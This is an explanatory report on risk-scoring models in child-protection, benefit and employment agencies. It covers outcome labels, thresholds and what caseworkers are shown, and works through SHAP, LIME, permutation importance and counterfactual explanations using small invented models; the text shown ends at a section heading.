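# Explaining Risk Scores to Caseworkers: Lists of Main Indicators, Their Limits, and Regular Model Review

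## What a risk score is and what caseworkers are shown

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a defined outcome is for one person or case. Public agencies compute risk scores from their records and use them to choose whom to help, check or investigate first. The model's inputs, such as a person's age, months unemployed or number of earlier reports to a child-protection hotline, are called indicators, or features in machine learning. Some agencies show caseworkers only the score. Others also show a list of main indicators, which are the few inputs that counted most in that person's score. A few agencies show caseworkers neither the score nor the list.

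Employment services score jobseekers for the risk of long-term unemployment, so that counsellors can spend their time on the people least likely to find work unaided. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) reports that the United States had such a system running in 1996 and Australia in 1998. Child-protection agencies score hotline reports and open investigations for the risk that a child will come to serious harm. Benefit agencies score claims for fraud and error. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) produces a score for every recipient of housing benefit. Courts and prisons score people for the risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes American defendants whom software had rated high or low risk.

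### From record to decision

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, describes how its Pennsylvania hotline gets from a report to a decision. When a caller reports suspected neglect, a call screener checks the account against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and matches the names against the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, which returns a whole number from 1 to 20. The number is a position on a scale, so a score of 18 does not mean an 18% chance. Developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 available indicators.

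The county wanted a risk score because the records on a referral hold far more information than a worker can use systematically in each case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes hundreds of data elements on the children and adults in a referral, and hotline staff make more than 80 decisions a day.

A threshold is the score at which the tool's recommendation changes, and the agency sets it. In Allegheny, when the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal. Otherwise, the screener sees the number and the software preselects nothing. Supervisors may override the recommendation,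 and the county reports that they do so regularly. In one early study, they overrode about a quarter of the preselected investigations. If the county investigates, the investigator never sees the score.

### The outcome label

Developers can train a model only on recorded events. The event they use, called the outcome label, may only stand in for what the agency cares about. Allegheny's label is a judge's order, within two years of the report, to remove the child from home. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is a different event. A child whose harm goes unnoticed has no removal order, so that child appears as safe in the training data. A removal order also depends on what investigators, lawyers and a judge did, as well as on what happened to the child. If the agency watches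 some families more closely than others and so removes their children more readily, the model will give those families higher scores, and "earlier contact with the agency" will appear on their lists of main indicators for a reason that has little to do with danger.

The county has changed its label once. The first version of the tool also predicted re-referral, meaning another call about the same child. Officials dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, examines how design choices can function as policy decisions, and the choice of label is a clear example.

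The label can vary considerably between agencies with the same purpose, as it does among employment services. The entries below come from the comparison by Desiere and colleagues and describe the situation in 2019.

| Employment service | Outcome label | Must caseworkers use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Unemployed for 6 months | No |
| Flanders (Belgium) | Unemployed for more than 6 months | Yes |
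| Denmark | Unemployed for more than 26 weeks | No |
| Netherlands | Unemployed for 12 months | Yes |
| Australia | Unemployed for 12 months | Yes |
| United States | Uses up the 26-week entitlement to unemployment insurance | Yes |
| New Zealand | Lifetime cost of income support | Yes |

Someone who finds work in the ninth month counts as long-term unemployed in the Flemish data but as a success in the Dutch data. An indicator that separates quick job-finders from slow ones may therefore matter a lot in one model and very little in the other.

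In fraud work, the label can depend on the judgement of the agency's own staff. DWP uses a model to score requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refuses payment, so a referral would count as correct even if staff wrongly refused an honest claimant.

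### Reasons for a score, a recommendation and a decision

Two households in Allegheny could both score 19, one with a four-year-old and the other with children aged 16 and 17. Only the first would fall under the high-risk protocol, because of the county's rule about children under 16. A list of main indicators could in principle be the same for both, since it explains why the model gave a 19. An explanation of the recommendation also has to include the threshold and the age rule, which managers wrote and which are not part of the model. Austria's employment service has a comparable rule that places jobseekers under 25 in the middle of its three service streams even when their score is low.

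A recommendation can also depend on staffing. New York City's child-protection agency has the capacity to review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, or 6%, and picks those with the highest scores. If it doubled the review unit, thousands more families would be reviewed without any change in their scores or records. An honest explanation to a parent of why their family was selected would therefore have to include the size of the unit.

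Caseworkers have their own reasons for a decision, separate from the indicators behind the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that researchers who observed its screeners found they pieced together a causal story from the details of the allegation and used it to decide whether to rely on the score or overrule it. If a screener decides based on what the caller described but copies the list of main indicators into the file as the grounds, the file gives the wrong reasons for the decision, even if the list is accurate.

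### One case and all cases

An explanation method assigns each indicator a contribution, which is the number of points it adds to or subtracts from one person's score. Overall importance is how much an indicator matters across everyone the model scores, and one common way to measure it is to average the size of the contributions. Indicators can rank very differently on the two measures.

Suppose a model scores 100 jobseekers (the numbers here are invented). Months unemployed raises or lowers each person's score by 10 points. A serious health limitation adds 40 points, but only two of the 100 people have one, so it contributes nothing to the other 98 scores. The average size of the contribution is 10 points for months unemployed and (2 × 40) / 100 = 0.8 points for the health limitation. Months unemployed therefore ranks first overall, with an average more than twelve times as large, but the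 health limitation ranks first on the lists for the two people who have one, where its contribution is four times as large.

An analyst who looks only at the overall ranking could miss a coding error in the health field, even though that field dominates two people's scores. A counsellor who sees both of those people in one week could wrongly conclude that the model relies mostly on health information.

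### What the caseworker sees

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), did not tell its caseworkers, families or the families' attorneys when its predictive tool flagged a case. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) drew on an internal audit to describe the tool, which an in-house data team launched in 2018. It used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. The auditors found that the tool predicted past harm better than ACS's earlier criteria, such as a child being under one year old. They also wrote that, because severe harm is so rare, the tool's predictions about the hundreds of cases it picks out "are more likely to be incorrect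 than correct".

In the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), ACS states that it computes a score on day 10 for every child in an active investigation and gives the investigation the score of the child at highest risk. The model is trained to predict a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the following 24 months. ACS has retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. According to The Markup, the model previously relied on cases from 2013 and 2014. ACS does not share the scores with investigators or with the unit that reviews the selected cases.

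Accounts differ on how much happens after a case is selected for review. The city says reviewers look for gaps in required documentation or practice and ask the field office to close them. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that a senior specialist may also direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts or to consult the agency's lawyers. ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes how cases end.

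DWP also withholds the score. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's published record of the tool, describes how officials receive a mix of high-risk requests and control cases, with no risk rating and no indication that the model made the referral. The department presents this as a guard against human bias. Because the cases are mixed, a DWP official cannot tell a high-risk request from a control, whereas a reviewer in New York who knows that the unit takes the highest-scoring cases can infer a high score from receiving a file. Mixing the cases also lets DWP compare refusal rates in the two groups, which is how it concluded that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. However, an official who does not know about a score cannot notice when it rests on an outdated record.

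Allegheny's screeners see a number or a protocol label, without reasons. They did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them, and some reran the tool with slightly altered entries to work it out. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, as Wildeman and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

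Estonia's employment service shows counsellors the reasons along with the score. Before 2020 they worked through roughly 45 indicators by hand. Leinuste (2021), in *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES*, describes the display that replaced this: a 36% probability of moving into employment (marked "very low"), an 18% probability of returning to unemployment, and the main factors behind the assessment. The label "very low" is added to the estimate using cut-offs that somebody had to choose. Counsellors must enter feedback on the assessment, up to the 65th day after registration.

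The OECD's *OTT2* (2026) describes the successor, which updates the score as a jobseeker's situation changes and shows how the main factors shift over time. The score also has greater consequences now. In a pilot that began in April 2026, the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk no longer have to attend counselling, so fewer of them will meet a counsellor who might notice a wrong score.

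### Who needs an explanation, and for what

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects with public agencies and non-profits to sort the uses of explanations by reader. The analyst who builds or maintains the model needs to find faults, as in the paper's example of a police department's system for spotting officers at risk of misconduct. The department rules on whether an incident was justified long after the incident. If that ruling gets into the training data, the model will look accurate in testing because it has information from the future. An analyst who finds "case state" near the top of the indicators can catch the error. The analyst therefore needs the exact fields and their influence across all cases, and a short list in simplified wording would hide the evidence.

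A caseworker needs to judge when to override a risk score. Amarasinghe and colleagues imagine a city in which 5% of homes contain lead hazards and a model whose selections are right 30% of the time. The model is six times better than random inspection but still wrong about seven in ten of the homes it selects, so an inspector who could tell the bad selections from the good would add a great deal. A list of main indicators might help if it includes something the inspector can check, such as a renovation that the records missed. It would help more if it came with a note of what information the model never receives. They offer this as a possibility, and they note that most user studies of explanation methods had recruited people in research settings, such as online crowd workers.

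Caseworkers also read such lists for ideas about what to do, which is riskier because an indicator can contribute to a score without causing the predicted outcome. For example, "No driving licence" may raise a jobseeker's score only because people without licences tend to live where jobs are scarce, in which case driving lessons would change little.

People who are scored need to be able to contest their scores. To do that, they need to see the actual values the agency used, so they can spot false ones, and have some indication of what could change the result, since they may be able to reduce a debt but can't change their age. They also need to know that a score exists. Vice reported that when New York State's comptroller asked whether members of the public could complain about the ACS tool, the agency replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint" because the algorithm only flags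 cases for staff to review.

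## Computing the list of main indicators for a case

Analysts produce a list of main indicators by running an explanation method, which gives every indicator in the model a contribution to the person's score, and then keeping only a few of the indicators. Explanation methods define a contribution differently, so two of them can give the same indicator different numbers of points for the same person. The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

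### A model with three indicators

Suppose an employment service scores jobseekers for the risk of staying out of work, using this invented model:

Score = 10 + 20L + 10A + 10Q + 20LA

L is 1 if the person has been unemployed for over a year, A is 1 if the person is over 55, and Q is 1 if the person has no qualification; otherwise each is 0. The last term, which statisticians call an interaction, adds 20 points only when L and A are both 1. Being unemployed for over a year therefore raises the score by 20 points for a person aged 55 or under and by 40 points for a person over 55.

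| Indicators present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| L | 30 |
| A | 20 |
| Q | 20 |
| L and A | 60 |
| L and Q | 40 |
| A and Q | 30 |
| L, A and Q | 70 |

A jobseeker with all three indicators scores 70, and the reference person, who has none, scores 10. That leaves 60 points to divide among the indicators.

### Coefficient times value

Without the last term, the model would be linear, meaning each indicator would have one fixed weight, or coefficient, whatever the values of the others. The person's score would be 50. An analyst could multiply each coefficient by the person's value for that indicator and get contributions of 20, 10 and 10 points. These add up to exactly 40 points, the difference between the person's score and the reference person's score of 10.

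Multiplying the coefficient by the person's value works less well for an indicator such as age in years, because no jobseeker has an age of zero. If a model adds half a point per year, a 20-year-old gets 10 points from age and a 50-year-old gets 25, so age would rank high on almost every list. The usual remedy is to multiply the coefficient by the difference between the person's value and the average (Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). If the average age is 40, age contributes −10 points for the 20-year-old and 5 for the 50-year-old.

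Even a linear model can have many indicators. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed explanations for a Colorado county whose child-protection model was a linear regression on 461 indicators, many with coefficients at or near zero. An agency can also choose a model that people can read without a separate explanation method. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (2025) explores this option with Swiss data.

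### Switching off one indicator at a time

In the three-indicator model, L has no single coefficient because its effect depends on A. An analyst could instead set one indicator at a time to 0, rerun the model and note how far the score falls. For a case with a score of 70, setting L to 0 lowers the score to 30, a drop of 40. Setting A to 0 lowers it to 40, a drop of 30, and setting Q to 0 lowers it to 60, a drop of 10.

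The three drops sum to 80, but the gap is only 60. Removing L removes the 20 interaction points, and so does removing A, so the analyst has counted them twice. If the analyst instead starts from the reference person, L alone adds 20 points, A alone adds 10 and Q alone adds 10. These sum to only 40 because they leave out the interaction.

Each drop still correctly describes the model, and a caseworker may want to know it. Zytek and colleagues built a page that shows, for each yes-or-no indicator, the score the model would give if that indicator had the opposite value. But an agency can't present the drops as shares of the score.

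### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among players who may be worth more together than separately. Analysts can use the same method to divide a risk score among indicators. They start from the reference person, add the case's indicators one by one, and record how many points each adds to the score. They repeat this for every possible order and average each indicator's points.

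| Order of entry | Points added by L | Points added by A | Points added by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, Q | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| L, Q, A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| A, L, Q | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| A, Q, L | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Q, L, A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Q, A, L | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** | **10** |

L adds 20 points if it enters before A and 40 if it enters after, because the 20 interaction points are added when the second of the two enters. Each enters second in half the orders, so each gets half of the interaction points on average. The averages, 30, 20 and 10, sum to the gap of 60.

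The general formula for the contribution of an indicator i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the contribution, in points.
- n is the number of indicators in the model, here 3.
- S is a set of indicators that have entered before i, and |S| is how many it contains. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set.
- v(S) is the score when the indicators in S have the person's own values and all the others have reference values. v(S ∪ {i}) is the score once i has joined them.
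- The exclamation mark is a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the indicators in S come before i.

L adds 20 points to the empty set (share 2/6), 40 to the set containing only A (1/6), 20 to the set containing only Q (1/6), and 40 to the set containing both (2/6). The weighted total is (40 + 40 + 20 + 80) / 6 = 30, as in the table.

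Lundberg and Lee brought this calculation together with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Their main argument for it is a uniqueness proof. They consider methods that explain a score as a base value plus one contribution per indicator, and they set three conditions:

- The base value and the contributions must sum to the model's actual score.
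- An indicator that is missing from the case must get a contribution of zero.
- If the model changes so that an indicator's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other indicators' values, its contribution must not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three. The switching-off method fails the first condition, since its drops overshoot by 20 points.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the division matches people's sense of who deserves credit. They told online workers about three men whose winnings depended on the best score any of them got on a quiz. The men scored five, four and zero, so together they won $5. Shapley values divide this into $3, $2 and nothing. The workers' answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. This supports using Shapley values to share credit in a simple story, but a caseworker reading a list about a real family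 has a harder task.

#### The reference group

Most models can't run with an indicator missing, so SHAP needs a rule for leaving one out. Analysts commonly keep the indicators in S at the person's own values, fill in the others with values from members of a reference group, and average the resulting scores. This shortcut treats the indicators as unrelated to one another.

The choice of group can change the list considerably. The table gives the contributions for the same jobseeker, whose score is 70, against three references. In the last row, 30% of jobseekers have L, 20% have A and 40% have Q, and L, A and Q are unrelated.

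| Reference | Reference score | L | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with none of the indicators | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| A person over 55 with neither L nor Q | 20 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| The average over all jobseekers | 23.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 6 |

When a person over 55 is compared with someone else over 55, age contributes nothing because the indicator is the same for both. A counsellor who saw the resulting list could wrongly conclude that the model ignores age. A statement that an indicator "added 20 points" is therefore incomplete without the reference person.

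Agencies and researchers often use the average over everyone in the data as the baseline. Chapin Hall's *New Method for Interpreting a Predictive Analytic Model in Child Welfare* applies SHAP to a model of the risk that young people in state care in Illinois will run away within 90 days, and interprets each contribution relative to "an average youth". Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that such an average may not match any actual person, which makes it hard for a caseworker to picture.

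#### Computing time and interactions

Three indicators give eight combinations. Wan and colleagues studied a European employment service whose model had 95 indicators, which give about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations, far too many to run. Analysts can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of combinations, but the estimates vary somewhat from run to run.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster exact method for tree-based models, which add up the results of many short sequences of yes-or-no questions. The method uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every combination. The paper estimated that explaining the predictions for one set of kidney patients' records by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time. The exact method also removes sampling noise, so the same case and reference group produce the same contributions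 each time. The employment service's model was tree-based.

A counsellor can't tell from the list "L 30, A 20, Q 10" that a year out of work counts for more in an older jobseeker, because the list gives only one number per indicator. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also compute interaction values, which separate what an indicator contributes alone from what it contributes jointly with another. In the invented model, these would be 20 points for L alone, 10 for A alone, 10 for Q alone and 20 for L and A together.

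In Chapin Hall's Illinois model, which had 29 indicators and drew on 8,255 periods in care, living with a sibling generally lowered the predicted risk of running away. But the interaction between age and living with a sibling raised the predicted risk for those under 15 and lowered it for those over 15. A list with separate entries for age and siblings would not show this.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple linear model that imitates the original one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a risk score runs as follows:

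1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some indicators switched off.
2. Run every copy through the original model and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original case, so that copies with fewer changes count for more.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using no more than K indicators, where the analyst chooses K.
5. Take the coefficients of the linear model as the contributions.

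Step 4 is to find the linear model g that minimizes Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the original model's score for it, g(z) is the linear model's score, and π(z) is the copy's weight. To stay within the limit K, Ribeiro and colleagues first select the K most useful indicators and then fit coefficients for only those.

The invented model has three indicators, so a case has only eight possible copies, including the unaltered one, and an analyst can use each once. Suppose each indicator switched off divides a copy's weight by four. The best-fitting linear model is then −2.8 + 36L + 26A + 10Q. It gives the jobseeker 69.2 points, close to the invented model's score of 70.

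The contributions depend on how fast the weights fall:

| Effect on a copy's weight of switching off one more indicator | L | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 36 | 26 | 10 |
| Cuts it almost to zero | 40 | 30 | 10 |

With equal weights, LIME gives the same contributions as Shapley values in this small model, but its linear model gives the jobseeker only 65 points. As the weights fall more sharply with distance from the jobseeker's case, the contributions approach the drops in the score from switching off one indicator at a time. An analyst can therefore change the explanation by changing the weights, without changing the model or the jobseeker's record.

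Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights are set by a rule of thumb, and they derive weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. These weights are unlimited for the full case and the reference, so the linear model must match the original score at both points, here 70 and 10.

LIME only requires running the model, so it works on any type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020) reports about 8.4 seconds per explanation for a neural network, whose many connected weights are very hard to interpret. The researchers had increased the number of copies to make the explanations more stable, since a small random sample can give a different list on each run.

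The Swedish employment service has used LIME for individual decisions. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the service's letters to jobseekers, describes a tool from 2020 that helps decide who may join a support programme called Prepare and Match. A neural network estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, and LIME ranked the indicators behind the estimate. In the study's example, a jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work, with age adding 0.4 percentage points to that figure and education subtracting 0.3.

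### Permutation importance

An indicator can contribute a great deal to scores without making them more accurate. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy across all cases depends on an indicator. The analyst takes past cases with known outcomes, shuffles one indicator's values among the people, and checks how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling keeps the same mix of values but breaks their link with the outcome.

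Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the measure as the error after scrambling divided by the ordinary error. A value of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the indicator, and a value of 2 means scrambling it doubles the error.

Suppose the model misjudges 200 of 1,000 past jobseekers. After the analyst shuffles "over a year unemployed", it misjudges 320, so the ratio is 320 / 200 = 1.6. Shuffling "no qualification" instead leads to 210 misjudged cases, a ratio of 1.05. The model relies much more on the length of unemployment than on the lack of a qualification.

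This gives a different ranking from averaging the size of the contributions, the method Chapin Hall used to identify age and placement with a sibling as the most important indicators in its model. An indicator with a large average contribution but a ratio near 1 changes people's scores without improving the predictions, so an analyst has good reason to look into it.

Neither measure can replace a list of indicators for one person. The health limitation in the earlier example, which only two of 100 jobseekers had, would also rank low on permutation importance because shuffling would change that field for at most four people. Zytek and colleagues therefore used SHAP for the page about a single case and permutation importance for a separate page about the whole model.

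### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's record that would alter the result. Suppose the employment service recommends intensive support at a score of 50 or more, so the jobseeker with 70 points is recommended for it. Switching off L lowers the score to 30 and switching off A lowers it to 40, so either change reverses the recommendation. Switching off Q lowers the score only to 60, so the recommendation stays the same.

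Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of indicators where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. L and A each qualify alone. L and Q together do not, because changing L is enough to change the decision.

The explanations depend on the threshold, whereas the contributions do not:

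| Threshold | Smallest sets that reverse the recommendation | Shapley contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | L; A | L 30, A 20, Q 10 |
| 35 | L; A and Q together | L 30, A 20, Q 10 |
| 25 | L and A together; L and Q together | L 30, A 20, Q 10 |

For the same person and model, the lack of a qualification affects the recommendation at a threshold of 25, but at 50 it has no effect, either by itself or as a necessary part of any set of indicators.

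The indicator at the top of a list may not affect the decision at all. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model that uses three yes-or-no indicators to score a case as A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ and approves it at a score of 1 or more. A case with all three indicators scores 22. The Shapley contributions are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃, so A₃ ranks first. But removing A₃ never changes the decision, because A₃ adds points only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough to reach the threshold.

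The Swedish tool had a related problem. LIME explained the estimated chance of finding work, but the recommendation also depended on how long the person had been unemployed and on thresholds that the agency adjusted. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance of finding work. The tool classes this person as too near the job market for the programme. If age had lowered the estimated chance considerably, the letter would list age as a factor behind the decision, even though age had made that classification less likely.

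#### Finding the smallest change

When indicators can take many values, the analyst has to define "smallest". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record, and y′ is the score the analyst wants to reach. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the record has changed. λ sets how much weight the gap between f(x′) and y′ gets, and the analyst raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

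Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each indicator by that indicator's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. They measure spread as the median absolute difference from the indicator's median. If the spread is six months for length of unemployment and one for number of previous jobs, a change of six months adds as much to the distance as a change of one job. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most indicators unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

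The choice of distance affects which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a distance that ignored each variable's spread, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. With their preferred distance, that grade stayed at 3.7 and the student's admission test score changed from 48 to 32.4. The search also changed the race of the two Black students in the example to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. If a counterfactual had left race unchanged, that would not have shown that the prediction was independent of race, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the ways in which a result depends on the record.

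With hundreds of indicators, trying every combination takes too long, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search that first tries the changes that reduce the score most. Analysts can also assign a penalty to changing each indicator, so that the search favours changes a person could make. An infinite penalty for age would remove "if you were under 55" from the jobseeker's explanations and leave only L. Even a change the person can make may not improve their real prospects, as with the driving lessons mentioned earlier.

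### From contributions to a list

SHAP can give a value to each of the 95 indicators in an employment model. The caseworker sees far fewer, and the rules for shortening the list affect what they learn about the case.

| Tool | Indicators in the model | Entries on the list | Direction of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment service studied by Wan and colleagues | 95 | 6 | Depends on the risk level |
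| Colorado child-protection prototype (Zytek and colleagues) | 461 | 10, with a button to see all | Raising and lowering |
| Swedish employment service, 2020 tool | 26 on the person, plus data on the postal area | 10 for caseworkers, 4 in letters | Not stated in letters |

#### How many entries to show

The number of indicators listed is a convention, and none of these tools derives it from the case itself. Zytek and colleagues at first displayed every indicator. One participant objected, "I only want to see the material risk and protective factors", and the team cut the default to ten. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023), which compares explanation methods on data from the Flemish employment service, takes the top 20 from both LIME and SHAP. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator,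 sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful".

With LIME, the analyst can set the length of the list in advance through K, the maximum number of indicators in the linear model. This differs from computing all the contributions and hiding most of them, because a linear model restricted to four indicators may give them different coefficients than a model that uses every indicator would.

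A fixed rule can also put an indicator on the list. In the Swedish letters, length of unemployment always came first, and LIME ranked only the rest. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* questions this rule because, for people who have been out of work for a long time, the estimated chance of finding work arguably affects the outcome more. The service upgraded its model in 2023, and *SPES’s Job Seeker Profiling* (Helgesson, 2024) reports that caseworkers still receive the recommendation with its most important factors.

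#### Indicators that lower the score

In the employment service that Wan and colleagues studied, counsellors saw six indicators for each person. If the model rated the person high-risk, these were the six that raised the risk most. For a low-risk person they were the six that lowered it most, and for a medium-risk person they were three of each. The list for a jobseeker just below the high-risk boundary would therefore include three indicators that lowered the risk. If a small change in the record moved that person over the boundary, all three would disappear from the list, even if their contributions had stayed the same.

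Whether an indicator can lower a score also depends on the reference. If the reference is a person with none of the three indicators, no indicator in the invented model lowers the score. If it is the average over all jobseekers, 40% of whom have no qualification, holding a qualification contributes 10 × (0 − 0.4) = −4 points. An agency that wants its list to include strengths needs a reference against which indicators can lower the score.

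Some designs show, for every case, both the indicators that raise the risk and those that lower it. The screeners in Colorado already weighed risk factors against protective factors when discussing a case, and told Zytek and colleagues that they usually listed the two side by side, so the team added that layout. In *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues built a prototype dashboard for the Portuguese employment service that marks indicators red if they raise the risk and green if they lower it.

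#### Grouping related indicators

Models often hold one fact in several fields. The Colorado model had a field for the child's age in years and separate yes-or-no fields for age bands, such as under one year old. In the first version of the display, an age band could have a large contribution while the age in years had almost none, which confused participants. Zytek and colleagues merged such fields into one entry and added up their contributions.

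The way an agency groups data fields can affect which indicators appear on the list. If a list has six entries and the last contributes 4 points, five fields about earlier jobs that contribute 3 points each will not appear. If the agency merges them into "work history", the new entry has 15 points and may come first. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* names 16 kinds of data, including up to four occupations that the person is looking for, and experience and education for those occupations. If the model stores these separately, fields about the occupations could fill a list of ten, or they could all be missing from it because each contributes too little.

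Shapley contributions can be added to get a figure for a group of indicators because they divide a fixed total, but this doesn't work for the drops from switching off one indicator at a time. In the invented model, L and A have Shapley contributions of 30 and 20, and switching off both together lowers the score by 50. Their separate drops are 40 and 30, which add up to 70. To get the permutation importance of a group, an analyst has to shuffle all its fields together.

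Merging also hides detail. A counsellor who reads "work history" can't tell which of the five fields to check for a mistake, so the display needs to let them expand the group and see each field.

#### How much the list leaves out

If the employment service showed only L and A from the invented model, the list would cover 50 of the 60 points, or 83%. Real models spread the score over more indicators. Suppose a person scores 40 points above the average in a model with 95 indicators, and the six on the list contribute 22 points. The other 89 contribute 18 points, about 0.2 each. Each contributes too little to be listed, but together they account for 45% of the 40 points.

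When some indicators raise a score and others lower it, comparing a list's contribution with the person's net difference from the average can be misleading. Suppose some indicators raise a score by a total of 45 points and others lower it by 35, leaving the person 10 points above the average. A list of raising indicators worth 30 points would seem to explain three times that difference, but it covers 37.5% of the 80 points of total movement (45 plus 35).

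An agency can account for the indicators left off the list by adding a line for their combined contribution. In the example with 95 indicators, the line would read "89 other indicators: +18 points". Where contributions have opposite signs, the list would need separate lines for the positive and negative totals, because large amounts could cancel out in a single total. The agency could also keep adding entries until the list covers a set share of the movement, such as 80%. The lists would then range from two entries for some people to thirty for others.

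## Testing whether the list reflects the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Analysts can rarely measure it directly, because nobody knows the true importance of each indicator in a complex model (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). They can still test a list by changing one thing at a time, such as the reference group or the random sample, and checking whether the list changes.

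The invented employment model is a good first test because we know exactly how it works. Its jobseeker has been out of work for over a year (L), is over 55 (A) and has no qualification (Q), and the model gives this person a score of 70. Compared with a person who has none of the three, the Shapley contributions are 30 for L, 20 for A and 10 for Q.

### Changing the reference group

Age disappeared from this jobseeker's list when the reference was another person over 55, and time out of work can disappear in the same way. Suppose the service runs a programme for people who have been unemployed for over a year, and an analyst uses the participants as the reference group. If 20% of them are over 55 and 40% have no qualification, their average score is 40, and the jobseeker's contributions become A 24, Q 6 and L 0. A counsellor would conclude that age is the main reason for the score and that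 a year without work did not affect it.

Neither list contains an error. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on research showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen. "Why 70, when the average jobseeker scores 23?" is a different question from "Why 70, when this other person over 55 scores 20?" *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the reference data as part of the question, not as a technical setting.

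The test is to compute the list in comparison with two or three groups that a caseworker might have in mind. If an indicator is prominent when one group is used but missing when another is, the screen has to show which comparison was made, for example "compared with everyone who registered this year".

### Adding an overlapping indicator

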